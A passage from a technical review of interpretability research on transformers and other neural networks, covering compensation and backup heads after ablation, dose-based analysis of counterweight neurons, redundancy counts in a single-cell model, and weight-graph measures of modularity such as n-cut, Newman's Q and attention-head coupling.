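Compensation also occurs between whole layers. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the language model Chinchilla 7B, later layers changed their output in ways that made up for part of the loss (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), call Rushing and Nanda's *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) the most systematic study of the subject. Rushing and Nanda traced part of the recovery to normalisation, which enlarges whatever an ablation leaves in the residual stream by rescaling it. Another part came from a small number of MLP neurons that counteract a head's output and do so less once the head is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

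### Finding backups by removing what they back up

A head that matters only when others are missing may score low in any test on the intact model. Gong and colleagues therefore ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen primary set, here the three name movers. A candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

score = (size of its effect with the primary set removed) − (size of its effect in the intact model)

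They measure the size of an effect as the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. An equal shift in all logits has zero variance, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The subtraction distinguishes heads that become important after the removal from heads that were already important. In the max(*a*, *b*) example, ablating *b* lowers the output by 0 while *a* is present and by 1 after *a* is removed. The difference, 1, is their interaction effect. When the primary set is larger, the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all its interaction effects with the removed units. The method gets this sum from two ablations per candidate but does not measure the separate terms, some of which may cancel.

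Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 remaining heads by this score and checked where the eight documented backups placed. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Ranking by | Result |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best conventional importance score in the intact model | 0.665 |
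| Effect of ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect between the two | 0.941 |

The ranking is less accurate at the top, where only four of the first eight heads were documented backups. The result depends on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random triples of heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these triples instead gave an average of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

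They also proved that a fully dormant backup can be invisible to tests of single units in the intact model. Their example amounts to a network with the output

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

where *q* is 1 if the primary unit is present and 0 if it is not, and the backup *b* has an activation of 1. A third unit *n* also has an activation of 1, but the output ignores it. While *q* = 1, the factor (1 − *q*) is zero, so neither a small change in *b* nor its complete removal affects the output. The same is true of *n*. Any score based on a unit's activation, the output's sensitivity to it and the effect of ablating it alone must therefore rate *b* and *n* equally. Once *q* = 0, the output is simply *b*.

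The proof does not cover comparisons between units, and Gong and colleagues used some of these to find the backups without removing anything. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output varied with that of the name movers scored 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attended to the right name from the end of the sentence scored 0.96, but this requires knowing what name movers do. A backup that seems irrelevant when ablated may still resemble the unit it backs up.

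A good ranking does not show that the heads produce the compensation, so Gong and colleagues tested this directly. They removed the name movers and held the eight documented backups at their outputs from the intact model, so the backups could not respond. The margin fell by a further 0.57. Holding the eight highest-scoring heads fixed lowered it by 0.90, while holding random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27, though the results for random heads varied widely.

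The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of primary head, the score correlated positively with the measured compensation in all but one, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other language models, the researchers removed four induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, along with ten heads chosen by the score. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same induction heads along with ten random heads, on average 6.7 times as much. A gradient-based score computed in the intact model did about equally well, at 6.9 times, so conditioning on the removal has a well-established advantage only for the name movers.

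### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that compensating units are dormant before ablation. They argue that these units already counteract the removed signal in the intact model, and that ablation ends this counteraction. An ordinary ablation compares only the intact and ablated states, so it cannot distinguish a unit that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to the signal.

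In one study, four instruction-tuned language models judge whether a statement is true or false. Each statement is paired with another that differs only in one fact, so their correct answers are opposite. In each model, one or two neurons, called the core, account for more than half of the margin between the right answer and the wrong one.

They describe any replacement for a core neuron's activation by a dose. If the neuron's activation is *a* on the current statement and *a*′ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value *v* is

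λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ, where *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and Δ = *a*′ − *a*

Suppose the activation is 4 and the partner's activation is 0, so *m* = 2 and Δ = −4.

| Replacement value | Dose | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1 | nothing changes |
| 3 | +0.5 | half of the signal remains |
| 2 | 0 | the neuron favours neither answer |
| 0 | −1 | the neuron signals the opposite answer |

Zero ablation here inverts the signal instead of only removing it. If the partner's activation were 3 instead of 0, the same zero ablation would give a dose of −7, far beyond full inversion. When a statement's activation is already 0, zero ablation changes nothing, and the dose is +1. An average over many inputs therefore mixes doses that the inspector did not choose. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair.

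To see how a later unit *r* responds, Ahmad and colleagues set the core to a dose λ and then give *r* the activation it has on the partner statement under the same dose. The resulting fall in the margin is *r*'s contribution *E*ᵣ(λ), which is positive if *r* supports the right answer and negative if it opposes it. Between λ = −1 and λ = +1, they found that this contribution follows approximately a straight line, which they call an affine law:

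*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

The term ownᵣ is the unit's contribution when the core favours neither answer, and the slope γᵣ measures how the unit responds to the core. Units with a negative slope are counterweights, and those with a positive slope are relays.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B. Its contribution, summed over true and false statements, was −2.14 in the intact model and +1.09 under full inversion. The line through these two points has a slope of about −1.6 and a value of −0.5 at dose 0. The neuron opposes whichever answer the core signals, so it counts against the right answer when the core signals that answer, and supports it when an ablation makes the core signal the wrong one. Someone who saw only the ablated model could mistake the neuron for a backup that had switched on.

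To test the law, the researchers fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9% of a unit's range of responses. Of the 81 units that the core can reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Slopes also tended to be steeper in units whose input weights lined up better with the direction in which the core writes, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

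These results cover one task and one position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose most promoted or suppressed tokens include words for truth or falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. The law stops applying beyond full inversion, where the response levels off, so it does not cover a dose of −7 like the one above. The two held-out doses also don't rule out a gently curved response. In GPT-2 small's circuit for naming the right person, seven of the ten heads that the intervention can reach follow the law, and all seven are counterweights.

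Ahmad and colleagues also disagree with Rushing and Nanda about normalisation. Rescaling the residual stream multiplies every direct contribution by the same positive factor, so it cannot explain why the Gemma neuron switched from opposition to support. Ahmad and colleagues measured this factor in three of their models and concluded that normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined. Gong and colleagues found a larger share in GPT-2 small. When they fixed the scale at its value in the intact model, the documented backups kept 81% of the increase in their effect, leaving about a fifth attributable to rescaling.

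Different kinds of ablation may explain much of this disagreement. Deleting the output of whole heads can remove a large vector from the residual stream and shrink the stream considerably, while replacing the activations of one or two neurons with those from a partner statement may not shrink it at all. The 4.5% figure therefore does not show that Rushing and Nanda overestimated the role of normalisation in their own experiments.

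### Dormant or standing compensation

Lowering the primary unit's activation, *p*, from 1 to 0 in steps could distinguish the two explanations. A backup that switches on might turn the output into max(*p*, 0.5), in which case the backup adds nothing until *p* falls below 0.5. A standing counterweight might add 0.5 × (1 − *p*), which grows as soon as *p* starts to fall. The table compares these two contributions with a measurement by Gong and colleagues, who scaled down the three name movers in GPT-2 small and recorded how much the margin fell when they then ablated a documented backup.

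| Share of the primary signal removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Standing counterweight | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Documented backups, average | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.104 |

The two toy units behave identically with no ablation and with complete ablation, so complete ablation cannot tell them apart. The real backups respond in nearly equal steps, which fits a standing response better than a switch. But these figures average over eight heads and many sentences, and a set of switches with different thresholds could also average to a straight line. A decisive test would measure one head on one sentence at many small doses, with normalisation held fixed. A flat stretch followed by a rise would indicate a switch.

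Even a straight line would not prove that a unit opposes the signal in the intact model. If *q* in Gong and colleagues' proof can take values between 0 and 1, the backup's contribution is 1 − *q*, which follows the affine law even though the backup is dormant in the intact model. Evidence of opposition would be a negative contribution before any ablation. The eight documented backups don't show this as a group, because their direct contribution in the intact model is +0.57. The other 133 heads do, and their contribution rises from −0.77 to +0.39 when the name movers are removed. Both kinds of compensation may therefore occur in the same model.

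An inspector could look for parts that always counteract another part by examining the weights and the intact model, but a part that starts compensating only when another is removed might not be detectable until the inspector removes the right one.

### Different relations under one label

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions among the same heads on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each pair has an ordinary sentence and a corrupted one with three different names, so that no name repeats. For every head, they compared the loss when only that head receives its activation from the corrupted sentence with the gain when the model processes the corrupted sentence and only that head receives its normal activation.

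The toy functions show why the loss from removing a unit can differ from the gain from restoring it. With max(*a*, *b*), removing *a* from the intact network leaves the output unchanged, but restoring *a* after removing both units raises the output by 1. With *a* × *b*, removing *a* lowers the output by 1, but restoring it alone has no effect. A gain much larger than the loss therefore suggests that other units can compensate for the head's removal, and a loss much larger than the gain suggests that the head depends on other units to be effective.

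Head 9 in layer 9, one of the three name movers, had the largest gain of all 144 heads (2.58) but ranked only 12th by loss (0.29). The nine heads in earlier layers that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern, with gains near zero. Neither ranking recovers the whole published circuit of 26 heads, though the top 26 by loss included all nine of these earlier heads, while the top 26 by gain included only one.

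Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tested whether the documented backups become more important when the name movers are missing. For three of the four that behave like name movers, the effect of ablating them changed by at most 0.02. These heads seem to contribute in much the same way whether or not the name movers are there. Other heads changed more:

- The loss from ablating backup head 2 in layer 10 rose from 0.05 to 0.31.
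- Backup head 2 in layer 11 worked against the right answer in the intact model, by 0.36, and supported it by 0.24 after the removal.
- Head 7 in layer 10, a negative name mover, went from opposing the answer by 1.25 to supporting it by 0.27.

The first of these looks like a nearly dormant backup, while the other two fit the account of released opposition. The label "backup" therefore covers heads that respond in quite different ways. This also complicates Gong and colleagues' test, because a score based on growth should not recover a head that does not grow. However, the two studies used different replacement values, so a head that hardly changes in one might change in the other.

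Heads inside the circuit also interact with heads outside it. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. While the circuit was intact, the other 118 heads supported the right answer, and ablating them alone lowered the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit was ablated, they favoured the wrong name, so removing them raised the margin. The interaction effect between the two groups was −2.52, so no fixed score for the 118 heads could describe their effect both with and without the circuit.

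The size of these interactions depends on how much the replacement changes the activations. When the corrupted sentence swapped the two names, the rankings by loss and by gain had a correlation of 0.92. With three different names the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. An inspector who uses only closely matched sentences may therefore see little interaction and wrongly conclude that the units work independently.

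Some test networks show hardly any compensation. Tracr compiles a written program into the weights of a transformer, and researchers use such networks to check whether their methods find the right circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any unit or pair of inputs in 99 of 129 compiled networks. A method can therefore find the right circuit in these networks even if it doesn't account for compensation.

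### Redundancy counts in a single-cell model

The word "redundancy" can also mislead when researchers count thousands of interactions. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of about 100 million cells. Kendiukhov grouped sparse autoencoder features into eight triplets, with one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, then ablated every combination within each triplet on 200 cells and measured the effects on features in layer 17.

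Of 5,000 measured effects, 4,703 were subadditive, meaning that the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Another 290 were roughly additive, and seven were superadditive. On average, the joint effect was 0.74 of the sum for pairs and 0.59 for triplets. Kendiukhov concluded that the model is massively redundant and has no logic gates that require several features at once.

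The toy functions suggest the opposite. When two units back each other up, as in max(*a*, *b*), removing both causes a larger loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. The function *a* × *b* gives subadditive losses, and for activations of 0 or 1 it is a gate that requires both units. The design of the triplets makes such dependence plausible. If a feature in layer 0 works through one in layer 5, removing either breaks the same chain, so removing both does little more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 small, where all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and one of the nine heads that detect the repeated name had a negative interaction effect.

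The choice of measure may also explain some of the subadditivity. Kendiukhov used Cohen's *d*, which divides an average change by a measure of spread. If this is the spread of the changes across cells, two equal and independent effects double the average but increase the spread by a factor of √2. Their joint *d* is then 0.71 of the sum, or 0.58 for three such effects, even though the units do not interact. Both values are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59. The one triplet that combined features from two biological pathways also scored 0.56, about the same as the triplets from a single pathway. That would be surprising if the low ratios came from features that carry the same information about a pathway. The clearest candidates for backup are the seven superadditive effects, four of which came from the mixed triplet.

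## Measuring whether the wiring divides into groups

In all but very small networks, an inspector cannot ablate every combination of parts, so it would help to know in advance which units belong together. The weights may contain this information. If they are strong within groups of units and weak between them, like the heat flows in Simon's building, the network has structural modularity, and the inspector can hope to study each group nearly on its own.

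### From weights to a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a network into a graph by making each neuron a node. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. The graph includes the input pixels and the output logits but not the biases. In a convolutional network, each node is a filter, and the strength of an edge is the sum of the absolute values of the weights connecting the two filters.

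To score a division of the graph, let the degree *d*ᵢ of node *i* be the total strength of its edges, and let the volume of a group be the sum of its nodes' degrees. The normalised cut, or n-cut, of a division into *k* groups is

n-cut = sum over all groups *X* of cut(*X*) / vol(*X*)

where cut(*X*) is the total strength of the edges that leave the group and vol(*X*) is its volume. A low n-cut means that little of each group's edge strength crosses its boundary. Dividing by volume stops a single weakly connected neuron from passing for a good group. All of its edges lead outside, so its term is 1, the highest possible.

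Take two triangles whose edges all have strength 1, and join them by one edge of strength *w*. Each triangle has a volume of 6 + *w*, because its three edges count at both ends and the joining edge counts once. The n-cut is therefore 2*w*/(6 + *w*). (A layered network contains no triangles, since its edges run only between adjacent layers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

Newman's modularity, *Q*, compares the edge strength inside groups with the amount expected by chance:

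*Q* = (1/2*m*) × sum over all *i*, *j* in the same group of (*A*ᵢⱼ − *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*m*)

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the edge between nodes *i* and *j*, and *m* is the total strength of all edges. The term *d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/2*m* is the expected strength if every node kept its degree but the edges connected nodes at random. In the triangles, a share 6/(6 + *w*) of the edge strength lies inside the groups, and the expected share is 1/2, so *Q* = 6/(6 + *w*) − 1/2.

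| Strength of the joining edge | n-cut | *Q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.357 |

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's edge strength that crosses the group's boundary. For *w* = 1 this is 0.143, or one seventh. Randomly assigning neurons to *k* equal groups would make this share about (*k* − 1)/*k*, so the n-cut would be close to *k* − 1. For 12 groups, the number Filan and colleagues mostly used, that is about 11.

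### Finding a good division

No known algorithm finds the division with the lowest n-cut quickly in a large graph. Spectral clustering solves an easier version of the problem, in which a node can have any number as its coordinate instead of belonging wholly to one group. The algorithm looks for coordinates *u* that satisfy

(*D* − *A*)*u* = λ*Du*

where *A* is the table of edge strengths and *D* has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Solutions with a small λ give similar coordinates to strongly connected nodes. The algorithm takes the *k* solutions with the smallest λ, which gives every node *k* coordinates, and then sorts nodes with nearby coordinates into *k* groups.

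For the two triangles with *w* = 1, the first solution has λ = 0 and gives every node the same coordinate, so it doesn't separate the triangles. The second has λ ≈ 0.20, and its coordinates are 1, 1 and 0.59 for one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 for the other. The joining edge brings the coordinates of the two nodes at its ends closer together, but the signs still separate the triangles correctly.

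### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

An n-cut means little without a null model, because uneven weights alone can lower it. If most weights are close to zero, some division will avoid most of the large ones by chance. Filan and colleagues therefore made 50 copies of each trained network, shuffled the weights within each layer of every copy, and divided the copies with the same algorithm they used on the original. A trained network that has a lower n-cut than all 50 copies is more clusterable than the values of its weights alone would explain.

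The networks in the table were pruned during the last part of training, which set 90% of their weights to zero. Some were also trained with dropout, which silences random neurons at each training step. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST of small pictures of clothing.

| Network and dataset | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all their copies |
|---|---|---|---|
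| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 9.03 | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 8.11 | 9.13 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 10.38 | 10.06 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

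The fully connected networks pass the test every time, but the small convolutional ones are less clusterable than their shuffled copies. For VGG, a larger convolutional network, the result depends on dropout. Without dropout, shuffling lowers the n-cut by more than half. Perhaps a few very large weights dominate these networks, and shuffling scatters those weights into small, nearly isolated groups.

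Filan and colleagues did find such groups in the fully connected networks when they penalised large weights. The n-cut sometimes fell almost to zero because a few small sets of neurons had become practically disconnected from the rest. This was an excellent score, although most of the network remained undivided. They retrained until the n-cut was clearly above zero, so their results for this kind of training leave out the measure's most visible failures.

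Six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Their n-cuts were only 0.9% to 7.2% below the average for their copies. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut of the six, at 2.91, but its copies averaged 2.94. Its low n-cut therefore comes almost entirely from what shuffling preserves, mainly an architecture that its designers had divided into parallel branches.

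The method first appeared in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which the 2021 paper replaced. The earlier experiments divided fully connected networks into four groups and compared each network with 320 shuffled copies. Without dropout, seven of ten networks trained on MNIST were more clusterable than all their copies, as were all ten trained on Fashion-MNIST. The 2021 paper repeats these figures. On CIFAR-10, only one of ten networks was more clusterable than all its copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. The CIFAR-10 networks labelled only 42% of test images correctly, and the 2021 paper used VGG for that dataset instead.

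The 2020 paper also calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Its MNIST networks, divided into four groups, had an average n-cut of 2.00, compared with 2.04 for the shuffled copies. An n-cut of 2.00 with four groups means that about half of a typical group's edge strength crossed the group's boundary. For the pruned MNIST networks of 2021, with 12 groups, the share is 74%. Both sets of networks are far from near-decomposability in Simon's sense.

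### Learning and the division of tasks

Pruning lowers the n-cut even when a network has learned nothing. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, which the networks could not learn. The average n-cut was 10.29 before pruning, no lower than in untrained networks, and 9.34 after pruning, almost the same as the 9.33 for shuffled copies. With only 3,000 random images, networks trained without dropout memorised every label. Each of these ten networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. Clusterability beyond that of the shuffled copies therefore seems to come from learning something, even if only arbitrary labels.

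Filan and colleagues tested whether a task with separable parts produces separate groups by squeezing two digits side by side into one image. In one version, the digits were equal and the label was that digit, so either half was enough. In the other, the digits were independent and the label was the last digit of their sum, so a network could usefully process the halves separately before combining them. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below that of the shuffled copies for independent digits and only 0.11 below for equal ones. With clothing pictures, the two reductions were similar, at 0.41 and 0.35.

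Another experiment contradicted the idea. If each kind of image had its own region of the network, networks trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should have had a lower n-cut than networks trained on either alone. Their average was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. Filan (2024), whose dissertation *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* includes this work, calls the results on datasets ambiguous and says that no simple theory predicts them.

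### What the graph leaves out

Two networks can compute the same function but have very different graphs. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so dividing its outgoing weights by 10 as well leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

A chain of four neurons joined by three weights of 1 shows how much this matters. Cutting the chain in the middle gives two groups with a volume of 3 each and an n-cut of 1/3 + 1/3 = 0.67. Rescaling the second neuron changes the weights to 10, 0.1 and 1, and the n-cut of the same division falls to 0.1/20.1 + 0.1/2.1 = 0.05. The chain now looks almost perfectly divided, although every signal still passes through the middle.

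Filan and colleagues correct for this only when they train a network to be clusterable, because such training would otherwise lower the n-cut by rescaling neurons. After each training step, they rescale every hidden neuron so that its incoming weights and bias have a fixed combined size. Ordinary training does not optimize for a low n-cut, but the neuron scales it happens to produce still affect the uncorrected score. Shuffling a whole layer also evens out differences in neurons' total connection strength, so part of the gap between a network and its shuffled copies could come from those differences rather than from grouping. The chance term in *Q* avoids this problem because it keeps every node's degree.

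The analyst also chooses the number of groups. Filan and colleagues repeated some of their tests on pruned, fully connected networks with 2, 4, 7 and 10 groups. The results for 4, 7 and 10 agreed with those for 12, but with two groups none of the 40 networks scored below all its shuffled copies. They suggest that the findings hold for any number that is not too small. Two groups may be an exception because the lowest-scoring way to divide a layered network in two is to separate early layers from late ones, which scores equally low after shuffling. Algorithms that maximise *Q* determine the number of groups themselves, but the analyst usually still has to choose a resolution setting that favours larger or smaller groups.

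A strong weight may also carry little signal. The neuron that always outputs 5 could have a very large outgoing weight and still carry no information about the input. Two strong weights with opposite signs can cancel if the neurons behind them are always active together. Filan and colleagues drop neurons that pruning has completely disconnected, but they use no activations. The advantage is that their result does not depend on a choice of inputs. Filan's dissertation treats structural separation and functional specialisation as two components of modularity. The graph measures only the first, so a separate test is needed to find out whether the groups have distinct jobs.

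### Training a network to divide

Changing how a network is trained can make its wiring easier to divide into groups. Filan and colleagues changed only the starting weights. They gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, then trained and pruned as usual. On MNIST, the n-cut fell from 8.88 to 5.75, while accuracy was 98.3% instead of 98.4%. Networks can therefore reach almost the same accuracy on the same task with very different wiring, and a network's clusterability depends partly on its starting weights. A milder version of the method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

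Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, first tried to split layers of ordinarily trained networks, using spectral clustering on one weight matrix at a time. Their measure of clusterability is

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

If a layer has two weights of 3 inside groups and two weights of 1 between them, *C* is 18/20 = 0.9. The share of unsquared weight inside the groups is 6/8 = 0.75, so *C* gives small connections between groups less importance than the n-cut does. A random division into *k* equal groups has an expected *C* of 1/*k*.

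On CIFAR-10, the best division into two groups scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues describe such groups as highly enmeshed and unhelpful for interpretation. Grouping weights whose gradients were similar during training helped a little. Even the 0.6 may overstate how separate the groups are, because the chance level assumes a division made without looking at the weights. The algorithm searches for a good division, so it might score above 0.5 on a shuffled matrix too.

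They then added a term to the training loss that rewards a high *C*. The groups are equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, fixed in advance, so training must fit the weights to them and cannot discover other groupings. The added term had a large effect on Pythia-70m, a small language model, after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

| Number of groups | Chance | *C* before | *C* after |
|---|---|---|---|
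| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

Training for clusterability also made the network's circuits smaller. For each class in CIFAR-10, Golechha and colleagues removed every connection the network did not need. Ordinary networks kept on average 61% more parameters than clustered ones. On MNIST, they kept 8% to 68% more, depending on the digit. A small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, solved the task completely with almost no weight on connections between groups. It appeared to use the same algorithm as an ordinary transformer.

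Golechha and colleagues report no overall loss of performance on the tasks they tried. In GPT-2 small, however, the highest *C* that a layer could reach before performance suffered varied between layers and was mostly lower for an MLP's output weights than for its input weights. They also show mathematically that a divided layer can represent fewer functions than an undivided one. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a layer grows exponentially with its number of neurons, so several small groups hold far fewer than one large layer. This leaves less room for superposition, which makes the network easier to inspect but could hurt its performance if it needs that room. They leave the trade-off on harder tasks and larger models to future work.

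In the language models, the added term applies only to the MLP weights. Attention heads still read from and write to the whole residual stream, so they can mix information that the MLPs keep separate.

### Groups of attention heads

Edges between adjacent layers describe a transformer poorly because any component can communicate with any later one through the residual stream. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, instead compares the directions in which one component writes with those from which another reads. If *W* is the writer's matrix and *R* the reader's, their coupling coefficient is

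*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (This *C* is unrelated to the clusterability measure above.) It ranges from 0, when the reader ignores everything the writer produces, to 1, when both use the same single direction. Multiplying either matrix by a constant does not change it, so the rescaling that changes an n-cut leaves the coupling between two neurons as it was.

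For two neurons, the coefficient *C* is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their directions. In a stream of three dimensions, a neuron that writes along (1, 0, 0) and one that reads along (0.6, 0.8, 0) have *C* = 0.6 and *C*² = 0.36. If one of the directions were random, *C*² would average 1/3, because the squares of a unit vector's three components add up to 1 and no component is favoured. In *d* dimensions, this chance level is exactly 1/*d*. A *C*² of 0.36 is therefore close to chance in three dimensions but about 276 times the chance level in GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 dimensions.

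Wang scored every pair of writer and reader in seven language models. A head reads the stream in three ways, which are scored separately: to determine what it looks for, which positions match and what it copies from them. In every trained model, 70% to 89% of the scores for pairs of heads were more than two standard deviations from chance, compared with 2% to 3% of scores, counting both directions, in randomly initialised models. Some pairs in the trained models were strongly coupled, while others used directions closer to perpendicular than random ones would be.

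Scores above chance are therefore too common to define a connection. To build a graph of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, Wang compared each score with others of the same type at the same distance between layers, and kept 1,051 of 28,512 candidates. An algorithm that searches for a high *Q* then divided the 133 heads in the main connected part of the graph into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, with a *Q* of 0.283. That value is hard to judge alone, because a search for the best division will also find a positive *Q* in a random graph. The division was fairly stable, with five communities in nine of ten runs and six in the other. Each of the five communities spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so they do not simply follow the architecture.

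One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads and two of the three name movers from the Mary-and-John circuit. Wang tested its importance by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The model cannot predict the first block but can predict the second by copying, so the fall in loss between them measures in-context copying. Mean ablation of the whole community removed 94.7% of this fall. Ablating five random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer as the community, removed a median of 1.9% according to the main text and 2.9% in the appendix. The table uses the appendix figures.

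| Model | Heads in community | Copying lost without five main induction heads | Without the community | Without random heads from the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% |

A loss above 100% means that the model predicted the copy worse than the original block. In GPT-2 medium, ablating only the obvious heads would suggest that they are almost dispensable, whereas the community derived from the weights includes most of what copying depends on. In GPT-Neo, however, ablating random heads from the same layers did almost as much damage as ablating the community. Only two of the 32 heads in those control sets came from the community, so its ablation is no evidence that its boundary is in the right place. Unlike Kousar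 and Zia's controls, these also don't match the size of the disturbance caused by ablating the community.

Wang attributes the community's larger effect to redundant heads that look unimportant individually. The figures for GPT-2 medium fit this explanation. Removing the other 42 heads reduced copying by 75.4%, so the interaction effect with the five induction heads is 93.4 − 75.4 − 4.7 = +13.3 points. In GPT-2 small, removing the other 25 heads reduced copying by 72.9%, and the interaction effect is 94.7 − 72.9 − 60.8 = −39 points. The negative value is a sign that the two groups depend on each other, although part of it arises because a model can hardly lose more than all of its copying.

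Wang ablated only the community whose function was known in advance, and what the other four do is still unknown. Coupling also measures which channels the weights permit, not which ones the model uses. For neurons, some evidence suggests that the model does use them. On ordinary text, the activations of closely aligned pairs had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

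Even a community that passes the ablation test is not isolated from the rest of the model. Wang also used the weights to find two directions in the residual stream that copying depends on. Deleting them throughout GPT-2 small removed 92.3% of copying but raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6, which cuts the probability of a typical correct token to about a fifth. Deleting two random directions raised the loss by only 0.1. The heads that copy probably share these directions with heads that do other work.

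## Testing whether groups of units do separate jobs

Dividing a network into groups based on its weights shows where the strong connections are, but not what any group computes. Two groups with few connections between them may do the same job, or each may do part of every job. Functional modularity is the degree to which groups of units do different jobs that can be removed separately. Measuring it requires studying how the units behave, usually by removing some of them.

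A group of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if keeping only that group preserves it. Neither property implies the other. For example, if the output is max(*a*, *b*) and both activations are 1, either unit is sufficient but neither is necessary. If the output is *a* × *b*, both units are necessary but neither is sufficient.

Showing that groups of units do separate jobs also requires comparing behaviours. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) describes something similar in six language models tested on 46 tasks. The researchers found the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for one task, replaced their activations with values from an alternative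 input, and tested the model on another task. Disabling the neurons for language tasks largely preserved the models' reasoning but introduced errors of syntax and word form. Disabling those for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is evidence that some jobs have their own neurons, but the researchers chose the jobs in advance, and the test gives little evidence about how the other neurons divide.

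### How separate the wiring has to be

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built a network whose structural modularity they could control. It has two halves, each with 100 densely connected neurons. Each half receives one handwritten digit, and which of the two digits the network must name depends on whether they are both odd or both even, or one of each. Each half could therefore recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

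The researchers varied *p*, the fraction of the 10,000 possible connections from each half to the other that the network actually had. For this design, Newman's modularity is

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

which is 0 when every connection between the halves exists and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as they disappear. Béna and Goodman then measured how much each half specialised in its own digit:

specialisation = (own − other) / (own + other)

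This has the same form as the selectivity index for single neurons. They obtained the two scores in three ways:

- They passed each half's output through five neurons, retrained only the weights after those five, and measured how accurately the half could name each digit.
- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best named a given digit and counted how many lay in each half.
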